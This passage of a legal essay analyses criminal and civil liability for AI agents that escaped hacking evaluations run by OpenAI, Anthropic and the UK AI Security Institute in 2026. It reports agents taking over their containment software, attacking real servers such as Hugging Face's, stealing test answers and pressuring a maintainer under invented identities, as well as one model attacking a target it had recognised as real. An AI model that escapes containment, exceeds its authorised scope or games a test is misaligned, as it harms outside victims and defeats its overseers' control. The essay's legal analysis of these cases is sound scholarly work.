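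If a prosecutor could prove intentional access, two of the three sets of incidents might reach those thresholds. OpenAI's AI agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and the harmful software in one of Anthropic's incidents ran on 15 systems. But the act defines damage as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data or systems, and courts have disagreed about whether copying data counts. Running hostile code on someone's server is more likely to count. AISI's case is the least likely to qualify, because AISI found no real-world harm.

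Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue under the CFAA on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. But victims can sue only over a violation of the act, so they would still have to prove intentional access. The act also bars claims for negligent software design, which suggests that Congress did not want it to become a general remedy for unsafe programs.

They advise companies to record every decision to remove a safeguard, including the risks, the containment the company was relying on and who approved it. They think a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This is probably right if the document shows that the staff had good reason to think the risk was small. But if it describes a serious danger that nobody then dealt with, it would give the prosecution proof of awareness, which is usually the hardest part of the case to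 prove.

### How reckless were the tests?

The four questions matter little for a federal hacking charge because of the CFAA's access requirement. They matter more in British law, where two hacking offences cover recklessness about damage, and for the new offences that some lawyers have proposed. The answers also differ quite sharply among the three organisations.

Anthropic has the best defence. The risk was substantial, because its models had instructions to break into things and an open internet connection. But Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, knew about the connection. Under the Model Penal Code, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. When the offence requires recklessness, the mistake does not have to be reasonable.

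Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. That admission helps someone trying to prove negligence, but it doesn't show that anyone was aware of the risk. Some transcripts in Anthropic's files recorded a model working out that its target was real, but they don't show awareness either unless somebody had read them. When staff found suspicious transcripts on 23 July, they stopped all of the company's hacking evaluations the same day.

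OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test in the same environment, after being told that it had no internet access. The website happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. Irregular was better placed than either developer to know what its own machines could reach, but if it too was mistaken, it was at most negligent. It paused the evaluations. If it had continued them after learning about the connection, it could no longer have used that mistake as an excuse.

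AISI is in a more awkward position because it knew the internet was open and had considered the danger. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also says it did not anticipate that the agents would use the connection against real people. If that is true, AISI was aware of some risk, but perhaps not the one that matters for recklessness.

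The dates make this harder to accept. AISI's evaluation started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. It included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in that incident, again without its filters. The law firm Mishcon de Reya had warned on 23 July that the next organisation in OpenAI's position might find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the consequences. AISI could fairly reply that OpenAI's agents had escaped through a flaw in their containment, whereas its own agents had legitimate internet access and no need to break out. But that does not explain why an agent that would attack outsiders for a better score in one test would leave them alone in another.

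The results suggest that the risk was substantial, at least for one model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Nobody had these figures when the evaluation began.

AISI says it gave the AI agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work in the conditions a human attacker would have. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the practice networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. The main weakness in AISI's position is that all its other evaluations already had fine-grained controls on network access, which makes it hard to argue that a completely open connection was necessary. But AISI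 also says that open internet access and disabled filters were common in the field, which would make a gross deviation hard to prove in America. In England the prosecution would not have to prove one, though AISI itself is generally immune from prosecution.

OpenAI is the most likely of the three to have been reckless. Its AI agents had already taken control of the software that was supposed to give them limited downloads and keep them off the internet. OpenAI took that software offline on 5 July, then resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July with another copy of the same program as part of the containment. The agents were back on the internet a day later. Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that the developers' position was like owning a tiger and not locking its cage. OpenAI did try to contain its agents, but it relied partly on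 a program it had just seen them take over.

OpenAI's defence would be that it fixed the flaws it had found. According to OpenAI, staff removed the shared login that the agents had been misusing, blocked the vulnerable parts of the program and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. A company that tries to repair its containment has not simply disregarded the risk. Whether OpenAI was reckless would then depend on whether two days of repairs were a reasonable response to agents that were exceptionally good at finding flaws.

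Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Missing a warning is negligence at worst, while understanding it and carrying on may be recklessness. A prosecutor would also need to show that someone understood that the agents might attack outsiders, not just get online or damage OpenAI's own systems. It is a separate question whether a company can be reckless when several employees each knew part of this.

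OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup and instructions. This is good evidence that the test conditions created much of the danger. But OpenAI measured this after the incident, so the result shows what the company could have learned beforehand, which is again closer to negligence than to recklessness.

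### The death in Tempe

No court has tried anyone for recklessness in testing an AI agent. The nearest precedent is probably a road test in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing there hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The computer was driving, with Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was in control. It had also programmed a one-second delay before its system responded to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had recently reduced the crew from two people to one.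 So Uber had removed one safeguard to test its system and relied heavily on a single employee's attention to protect the public.

That employee, Vasquez, was looking down for much of the time before the crash. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on a phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately and supervising its drivers poorly.

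In March 2019, before the board had finished its investigation, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest. Polk recommended further investigation of the driver, Vasquez. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

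Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The only conviction from Uber's test was therefore for recklessness, and the person convicted had the least control over the test's design.

Polk did not explain her decision about Uber, but the evidence against the two potential defendants was very different. A camera inside the car had filmed Vasquez, and records showed the activity on her phone. To make a case against Uber, prosecutors would have had to show what its managers knew about the danger and why their choices were unjustified, and there was an engineering reason for each choice. Uber could also argue that it had not disregarded the risk, because it employed Vasquez to watch the road. Her role also meant that prosecutors had someone else to charge.

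This precedent is uncomfortable for the staff who run AI evaluations. In the 2026 incidents, nobody had a job like Vasquez's, watching the AI agents continuously and stopping them. But AISI is introducing live monitoring, and Anthropic is expanding its own. This should make the tests safer. It will also mean that after the next break-in there may be an employee who saw an alert and let the run continue. That employee would be much easier to prosecute than the managers who approved the test.

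Still, a prosecutor in Arizona could choose among ordinary criminal charges because somebody had died. Homicide and endangerment laws protect people's lives and bodies, so they do not cover a laboratory that recklessly exposes other people's computers to an intrusion.

### Should reckless release be a crime?

Mishcon de Reya sees a gap in British law and raises the possibility of filling it with a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real damage online. Prosecutors would then not need to prove intentional access. But the law would have to define "release" carefully. OpenAI's research model was never meant for release in the normal sense, and an offence limited to products would not cover any of the incidents discussed here.

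*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Adding operators would achieve little by itself, because the act already covers companies. The bill's effect would depend on the mental element it requires, since OpenAI would have the same defence as before if operators still had to intend the access.

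Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, would extend liability beyond recklessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) is mainly about AI agents that hire people to commit crimes, but it also covers a user who gives an agent a lawful task and finds that the agent has broken the law to complete it. Krook proposes that users be liable on the basis of intent, recklessness or, for risks that are common knowledge, strict liability. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. A developer testing its own model is both its developer and its user, so under his proposal it could be guilty even if it had been careful.

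Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, makes the most detailed proposal in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). The proposal adapts a 2023 British law under which a large organisation commits an offence if it fails to prevent certain frauds. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would expressly include internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

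Slabe describes this offence as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed. Anthropic would be acquitted of recklessness because it did not know about the open connection, but under this offence it would have to convince a court that its failure to check was reasonable. The offence would probably not cover the AISI incident, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI developed the models and AISI deployed them, so no single defendant did both. There may also not have been enough harm. Replacing "developed and deployed" with "developed or deployed" would cover outside evaluators, but it might also make developers liable for tests they did not run.

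Proof would remain difficult under any of these laws. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts look for evidence about the people responsible for an AI system in how the system works. They would treat its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The safety architecture is useful evidence here, provided that courts look at the containment as well as the filters, because evaluators have good reason to switch the filters off. Using the system's predictions as a proxy for foresight is risky in a trial for recklessness, because an AI agent's prediction that it would harm someone may show that the harm was foreseeable, but not that any human foresaw it.

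The most serious objection to a new offence is that it would punish testing. The laboratories were trying to find out how dangerous their models were, as the public should want, and a company that released a model without testing it would avoid the risk of being prosecuted for a test that went wrong. Slabe partly agrees. He rejects strict criminal liability because convicting careful laboratories along with negligent ones would deter useful work, and he thinks strict liability fits better in civil law.

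The objection is much weaker against an offence that requires recklessness, because a laboratory could run the same evaluation lawfully if it took reasonable care over containment. The objection would be stronger if the offence applied only to tests, but Slabe's offence would also apply to public releases, and a company that had released a dangerous model without testing it would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

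## Treating the AI as an innocent agent

Even without new offences for AI companies, criminal law has an old rule for people who commit crimes through somebody else. An innocent agent is someone who physically commits an offence without guilt because another person uses them to commit it. The law treats that other person as having done the act personally. Mukherjee and Chang call an AI the "quintessential" innocent agent because it can carry out a complicated plan but cannot be guilty of anything.

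### The classic cases

In the 1570s an Englishman named John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their young daughter, who died. Krook uses the case to explain the innocent agent doctrine. The wife committed no crime because she did not know the apple was poisoned. Saunders was guilty of murder, even though he had not given the apple to his daughter himself and had meant to kill his wife.

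In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

Without this rule, Saunders and the mother might have escaped liability. Someone who gets another person to commit a crime is normally an accomplice, but if the person who did the act is innocent, there may be no crime to be an accomplice to.

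The doctrine requires that the user had the mental element for the offence, that the instrument was guiltless, and that the user caused the instrument to act. An instrument can be guiltless through ignorance, like Saunders's wife, or through incapacity. English law treats children under ten as incapable of crime, however well they understand what they are doing.

### Does the instrument have to be a person?

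The federal version is 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) (text on GovInfo). It applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if they or another had done it directly. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code covers someone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the offence. Section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code calls the same idea commission by proxy. In England the doctrine comes mainly from judges' decisions.

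| | What the user must do | The user's state of mind | Must the instrument be a "person"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) | Cause an act | "Willfully", as well as whatever the offence requires | The text does not say so |
| Model Penal Code § 2.06(2)(a) | Cause the conduct | Whatever the offence requires | Yes |
| Australian Criminal Code, s 11.3 | Procure the conduct | The fault element for each part of the offence | Yes |

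An AI agent is not a person, so only the federal statute fits it well. This probably matters less than it seems, because a prosecutor elsewhere could call the AI agent a tool and charge the operator directly. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) points out that the innocent agent doctrine is unnecessary if an AI is just a tool, but becomes useful if the AI looks so independent that its choices might break the chain of causation. A defendant could argue that an AI agent is too independent to be a tool but not enough of a person to be an innocent agent. I don't expect a court to accept this argument, because it would then have to acquit everyone who hacked through a sufficiently capable AI.

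### An operator who orders a break-in

The doctrine works well against people who use AI agents for crime. In November 2025 Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had used its model Claude to attack about thirty targets around the world, with a few successes. According to Krook, Claude did most of the work. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, which makes the case very close to the poisoned apple. They intended the break-ins, deceived Claude, and gave the orders that started it.

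The AI agent's freedom to choose its own method would not help testers who intended the crime. The mother in *Michael* did not foresee that a small boy would give her baby the poison, but she was guilty because she had supplied it intending the baby to die.

Liability is harder to determine when the AI agent commits a further crime that the operator didn't order. Krook relies on an older English rule that made people liable for crimes they had foreseen as a possible result of a joint criminal plan. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence, Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI, for cases such as hackers who use an AI to steal from a fund and unexpectedly shut down a power grid. The offence would require no mental element for the additional harm because the hackers were already committing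 a crime. That reasoning doesn't extend to a laboratory running a test, because the laboratory isn't already committing a crime.

### Tests with no guilty user

Anthropic wrongly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they were misinformed, much as Saunders's wife was. But Saunders knew about the poison, whereas neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. If Saunders had likewise not known that the apple was poisoned, the child's death would not have been murder.

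The innocent-agent argument fails against OpenAI for the same reason, and OpenAI's conduct is also harder to fit into the Australian rule. An English court said in 1975 that to procure something is to set out to see that it happens. OpenAI set out to have its AI agents break into practice systems, but the agents went to Hugging Face instead.

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes an older defence that resembles the laboratories' position. People accused of computer crimes have argued that a Trojan, a malicious program, controlled their computer without their knowledge. A British teenager was acquitted on this defence even though no trace of the program was found, because it might have erased itself. A laboratory could offer much better evidence, since its logs record the AI agent's actions. However, the teenager claimed that somebody else had planted the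 program, whereas a laboratory chose to run its AI agent. That choice does not prove criminal intent, but it makes it much harder for the laboratory to avoid responsibility altogether.

Krook fears that an AI agent could hire people who don't realise they are helping with a crime, in which case those people would be the innocent agents. Something similar nearly happened during the UK AI Security Institute's test, when an AI agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve harmful code. If the maintainer had approved it in good faith, a prosecutor would have faced an innocent person, a program that cannot be guilty, and testers who had not intended any of it.

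Krook works through five scenarios and asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer, or the people the agent hired would be liable in each. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew or intended, or whether it was negligent, and nine are no. These totals somewhat exaggerate the gap in liability, since five of the nine noes are for the AI agent.

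In the scenario closest to the 2026 tests, a user sets a lawful task and the AI agent commits a crime to complete it. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer is liable, because the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. I doubt that developers can still rely on a lack of foresight. Krook's examples include an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. That account was public before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

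### Is a reckless user enough?

Abbott and Sarch say that the user must intend the innocent agent to bring about the prohibited result, or at least know that it will. This is probably right for the federal statute, because it uses the word "willfully". But under the Model Penal Code, the user needs only the mental state that the offence requires, so recklessness is enough for an offence of recklessness.

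The textbook section *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* gives the example of someone who lends a car to an insane person known to like "mad driving". If the driver then puts people in danger, the lender may be guilty of reckless endangerment, but not if the lender didn't know the person liked to drive that way.

OpenAI was in a similar position when it resumed its tests in July, having just seen its AI agents take over the systems meant to contain them. But endangerment laws do not protect computers. The Model Penal Code's offence of criminal mischief covers reckless damage, but only to tangible property, which would exclude copied data and stolen passwords.

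The innocent agent doctrine would not be enough to sustain a federal hacking charge either. It could make the AI agent's actions count as OpenAI's, which would settle who accessed the servers, but it could not establish that OpenAI had the required intent.

### Hallevy's three models

Most writing on AI and criminal law starts from three models that the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy (2010) proposed in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. One of them, perpetration through another, is the innocent agent doctrine, and it treats the programmer or user as the guilty party. Kingston compares it to ordering a dog to attack someone.

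Under Hallevy's second model, natural and probable consequence, programmers or users are liable for offences they did not intend but should have expected. Kingston retells Hallevy's example of a robot that killed a worker in a Japanese motorcycle factory, supposedly after deciding that he threatened its mission. The accident happened in 1981, when factory robots had far too little judgement to make such a decision, but a modern AI agent could make one.

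This model covers both careless people with no criminal purpose and people who plan one crime through an AI that then commits another. Abbott and Sarch find the label odd because the traditional American rule applies to someone who is already an accomplice, such as a person who helps with a theft in which their partner foreseeably kills somebody. Laboratory staff have not joined any crime, so only Hallevy's careless programmer resembles them. The careless programmer's case is one of criminal negligence, and the main hacking statutes do not make negligent access a crime.

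Under the direct liability model, the AI itself would be the defendant. Kingston's example is a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit, since speeding usually requires no mental element. An AI defendant might have defences, such as a malfunction comparable to insanity or a computer virus comparable to intoxication. Hallevy's later paper, *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, presents all three models as fitting the current definitions of criminal law. This claim is hard to accept for direct liability as long as the relevant statutes apply only to persons.

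### Inferring intent from the system's goals

As part of their Operational Agency method, Mukherjee and Chang would infer people's intent from the goals they gave an AI system, including the rewards that shaped it in training. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection would be evidence that the developer intended to infringe. An instruction to maximise users' engagement whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence.

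Treating the AI as an innocent agent seems sensible for commercial products but could mislead a court about hacking tests. A hacking test has the same immediate goal as a real attack, so Anthropic's instructions look like intent to hack if the court ignores the part that described a simulation.

The method might be more useful for examining how a developer trained the model. If the developer had rewarded the model for finding answers by any route, including cheating, this would be evidence that the developer was careless about what the model would do in a later test. It would not show that anyone wanted the model to attack Hugging Face.

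### An AI agent that recognises the act is wrong

If Saunders's wife had recognised the poison and handed over the apple anyway, she would not have been innocent. A person who understands the crime they are being used to commit and goes ahead becomes an offender, and whoever is using them is no longer acting through an innocent agent. Some AI agents in the 2026 tests wrote reasoning that looks rather like such understanding.

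Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, and that in two of its four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its harmful software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but published it after concluding that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model was the only one to stop after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

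Under current law, all three remained innocent instruments because they were legally incapable of committing a crime, whatever they knew. A nine-year-old in England may know that stealing is wrong, but an adult who sends the child to steal is still the thief. An AI agent will be in the same position until a legislature makes it capable of committing crimes.

This result is also sensible, because otherwise a criminal who ordered an AI agent to rob a bank might escape liability as the perpetrator by showing that the agent had understood the order. But an AI agent's understanding does not make its operator guilty either. If Anthropic's staff believed that the target was fictional, the model's discovery that it was real did not change that belief.

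The written reasoning can still be evidence. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But the Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts, so the hearsay rule probably does not exclude a model's log. A party would still have to show that the log was genuine and relevant. Lawyers would also argue about what the log meant, since it is an imperfect record of how the model reached its decision. The prosecution could cite the condemnation of the attack in Mythos 5's reasoning, and the defence could cite the model's mistaken belief that no attack was happening.

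The reasoning a model logs during a break-in also can't prove that its operators were warned beforehand. It can at most give them notice before the next run, and only if somebody reads it.

Mukherjee and Chang would go further and treat a developer as knowing about any risk identified in its system's logs. They compare such logs to manufacturers' internal safety reports, which courts have long accepted as evidence of what a company knew. But an employee wrote those reports, and usually another employee received them. A particular transcript may have gone unread until Anthropic searched its records, which would make it poor evidence that anyone knew of the risk before then.

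### Punishing the AI itself

If the AI agent is the only participant that seems to have known what it was doing, some people will want to punish it. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI does not match what the public expects.

Abbott and Sarch make a careful case for punishing AI, although they eventually reject it. They focus on what they call hard AI crimes, where an AI does something that would be criminal for a human and no identifiable person can be blamed. They imagine a program that buys supplies for new Harvard students, learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, and causes several deaths even though everyone involved took reasonable care. A conviction could publicly condemn the wrong and might deter similar harm. Presumably it would deter companies that feared losing a valuable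 model, since convicting one AI would not deter another.

Abbott and Sarch argue that the law could define mental states by how a system behaves, in reply to the objection that an AI has no guilty mind. An AI would intend a result if it guided its actions towards that result and adjusted them when circumstances changed. It would know a fact if it answered questions, made plans and acted as though the fact were practically certain. By these tests, OpenAI's agents intended to get into Hugging Face's servers, and Opus 4.7 probably knew that its target was real. Mythos 5 probably did not know this, because it behaved throughout as though it were in a simulation.

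They compare an AI's guilt to a corporation's. If a company learns that its waste is leaking into a town's drinking water and does nothing about it, the law can treat the company as showing too little regard for other people's interests. An AI that could take account of those interests and failed to do so might be culpable in the same limited, legal sense.

Another objection is that some human is always to blame if one looks hard enough. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law should not make every momentary lapse a crime, so it has to accept that no individual will be guilty for some harms. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular fits that description, but this is a better reason to leave the case to civil law than to prosecute the software.

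Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) is open to holding AI systems responsible once they have adapted to their owners so much that nobody can trace their behaviour to a designer. It points out that the law already imposes consequences on corporations and dangerous animals. Whether or not this approach suits a household companion, it does not suit an evaluation, because the developer trained the model and the evaluator set up its environment and keeps the records.

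Punishing an AI also raises practical problems. Krook notes that if a court punished a single instance, a user could start another. If it punished the whole model, it would also affect every copy that had done nothing wrong. Withdrawing Mythos 5 over the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, would punish the whole model for what it did in about a fifth of its runs.

Abbott and Sarch add that legislatures would have to give AI some form of legal personality, which might encourage people to treat it as human and lead to demands for rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

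The most important objection to convicting an AI in these incidents is that its developer could then blame the AI. Convicting OpenAI's research model, which the company has already shut down, would cost OpenAI very little and would not pay for Hugging Face's clean-up.

Abbott and Sarch suggest one arrangement that would be useful even if nobody ever prosecutes an AI. Before a system operates, the law could require either a named party to accept financial responsibility for it or a fund to cover the harm. In Anthropic's tests, such a rule could have settled in advance whether Anthropic or Irregular would pay if the connection turned out to be open.

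## Vicarious liability: answering for employees, contractors and machines

When a human employee does damage at work, the law makes the employer liable, even if no one accepted responsibility in advance. This is vicarious liability, which means being liable for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them, even without being at fault. Lawyers call the employer's version *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If it covered AI agents, OpenAI might have to pay for the Hugging Face break-in no matter how careful its staff had been.

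### Crimes by employees

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers privately agreed to give back five cents to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping its sugar by water. Such rebates were a federal crime. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

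The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the railroad's arguments that fining a company really punishes its innocent shareholders and that no board can authorise a crime. Civil law already made companies pay for wrongs that employees committed in the course of their work and for the company's benefit, even if the employees had disobeyed orders. The judges thought that extending this rule to crime went "only a step farther". They also reasoned that punishing individuals alone had not stopped the rebates, because the companies got the business.

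The statute in that case expressly treated an employee's act as the company's own. Federal courts have since applied the rule far more widely. Under its usual modern form, a company is guilty if an employee committed the offence within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Forbidding the conduct isn't a defence. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction after the purchasing agent of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, joined an illegal boycott of suppliers, even though his managers had told him not to.

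English criminal law has traditionally been narrower. For offences with a mental element, courts look mainly at the state of mind of the senior people who direct the company, few of whom configure hacking evaluations.

### Civil wrongs by employees

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 2.04 makes employers liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07, employees act within that scope when they do assigned work or do something else under the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. For this purpose, an employee is a legal agent who works for an employer that controls, or has the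 right to control, how the agent does the work.

A principal's liability is narrower when its legal agent is not an employee. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the principal is liable for torts within the agent's actual authority and for torts it ratifies, meaning adopts afterwards. OpenAI neither authorised the attack on Hugging Face nor adopted it afterwards. Hugging Face would therefore gain little from a ruling that the AI agents were OpenAI's legal agents, unless the AI agents also counted as employees.

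### Where the chain breaks

The criminal and civil rules both require a person who did something wrong, and no employee of OpenAI or Anthropic broke into anything. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) points out that *respondeat superior* applies only if the employee committed a tort, so a court would first have to find that the AI agent's behaviour was tortious. But a tort is a breach of a legal duty, and the law places no duties on software.

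An AI agent also cannot be a legal agent. According to comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, principals and agents must be persons, capable of having rights and duties. The comment treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. It describes the position "at present", which leaves room for change, but Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against granting personhood to AI, as Mukherjee and Chang note.

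A company can be an agent, though, including one that supplies software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses Derek Mobley, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none. Mobley sued Workday, arguing that it was the employers' agent under discrimination law, and in July 2024 a federal judge allowed that theory to proceed. The alleged agent was Workday, not its algorithm. Similarly, a court could find that Irregular was Anthropic's legal agent, but not that Claude was.

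An AI agent's owner can still be liable if the law treats the agent as an instrument. If a delivery driver carelessly runs somebody over with a van, the driver's employer is liable. Likewise, if someone at OpenAI carelessly set up or supervised the test, OpenAI is liable for that person's carelessness. But Hugging Face must identify some human carelessness to win. This requirement matters more in Anthropic's incidents, where perhaps no single employee did anything that a court would call negligent.

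The law professor Mihailis Diamantis worries that this gap will grow. In a paper described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, he argues that companies will become harder to hold liable as algorithms take over their employees' work, because the law defines a company's state of mind through its employees.

### Treating the AI agent as an employee

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes treating some algorithms as employees. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over the algorithm and got substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's criminal or civil harms as if a human employee had caused them.

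OpenAI would probably meet this test. It trained the models, set their task and could shut them down, although it did not know where they were when the harm occurred. Control has to mean something more general than control at that moment, or the companies with the worst containment would be the least responsible. OpenAI also benefited, even though it never meant to sell the research model, because it learned things from the evaluation that it needed to know for its business. AISI controlled its own test but made no money from it, so a court would have to decide whether public knowledge is the kind of benefit required.

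The proposal still needs a way to say that the AI agent did wrong. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes two. Under the "fictive" approach, the test is whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Under the "actual" approach, the law would impose real duties on AI agents without giving them rights. O'Keefe thinks that real duties would supply the tort that *respondeat superior* requires, though he does not himself propose making AI agents employees.

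He prefers them mainly because future AI agents may do things that no human could do, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, and a jury can't easily imagine a person doing that. This is a fair worry about the future, but it hardly applies to these incidents, because people often use stolen passwords to get into company servers and courts know how to classify that conduct. The fictive approach would also be easier to enact. A 2025 Rhode Island bill that O'Keefe and colleagues cite would make developers of certain models liable for some injuries to outsiders if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it.

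In criminal law, treating AI agents as employees could change the result. A hacking charge against OpenAI fails on the known facts because no human intended the access. If the agents were employees, the prosecutor could rely on their purpose instead, and they were plainly trying to get in. Such a large change in criminal liability is a strong reason to expect courts to refuse to treat them as employees. The rule of lenity would favour OpenAI, and the Ninth Circuit has already called an AI agent a tool under the hacking statute. Even the railroad's conviction rested on an act of Congress that specified whose conduct counted.

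If Anthropic's models were treated as its employees, its criminal guilt would depend on which of them had believed its false instructions. Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation, so it would be hard to show that it knew it was entering a real system without permission. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A mistake is less of an excuse in civil law. In *Ranson v. Kitner*, a nineteenth-century Illinois case, wolf hunters had to pay for a dog they had honestly taken for a wolf. On that reasoning, a human contractor who damaged a real company's computers, believing they were props, might well have to pay too.

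There are also objections to applying vicarious liability to AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independent agency the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what "their agents" do. An employer could say that its AI agent had acted on its own, an argument that nobody accepts from the owner of a faulty machine. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, sets out criteria for any such scheme, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most available schemes fail them.

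*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests putting AI agents inside special companies, which it calls A-corps. A company is a legal person, so the difficulty about duties would disappear. But the owners could normally lose only what they had invested. If a laboratory placed a dangerous research model in a company with almost no assets, a future victim in Hugging Face's position could win its case and collect almost nothing. The article accepts that legislatures might eventually have to give these companies unlimited liability.

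### Was the break-in part of the job?

Even if the law treated an AI agent as an employee, a victim would have to show that the break-in fell within the scope of employment. The older Restatement (Second) of Agency, as quoted in *How to Count AIs*, excludes conduct that differs in kind from the authorised work, goes far beyond the authorised limits of time or space, or is too little motivated by a purpose to serve the employer.

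OpenAI could make a decent argument that the AI agents acted outside their permitted space, since the containment existed to keep them in one place and they left it. OpenAI could add that stealing the answers did not serve its purposes at all, because the theft spoiled the test.

Hugging Face would reply that OpenAI had assigned the AI agents to break into computers, and that they did this work in the wrong place. Courts have long held that employers can't escape liability just by showing that an employee broke their rules. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a rival bus and overturned the rival. His employer had given drivers printed instructions not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was competing for passengers, which was part of his job, even though he did it badly.

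The fact that the agent spoiled the test does not help OpenAI much either. Employees often harm their employer's interests while trying to do what it asked. A salesman who pays a bribe to meet his quota may cost the company far more than the sale is worth, but he is still doing the work he was hired to do.

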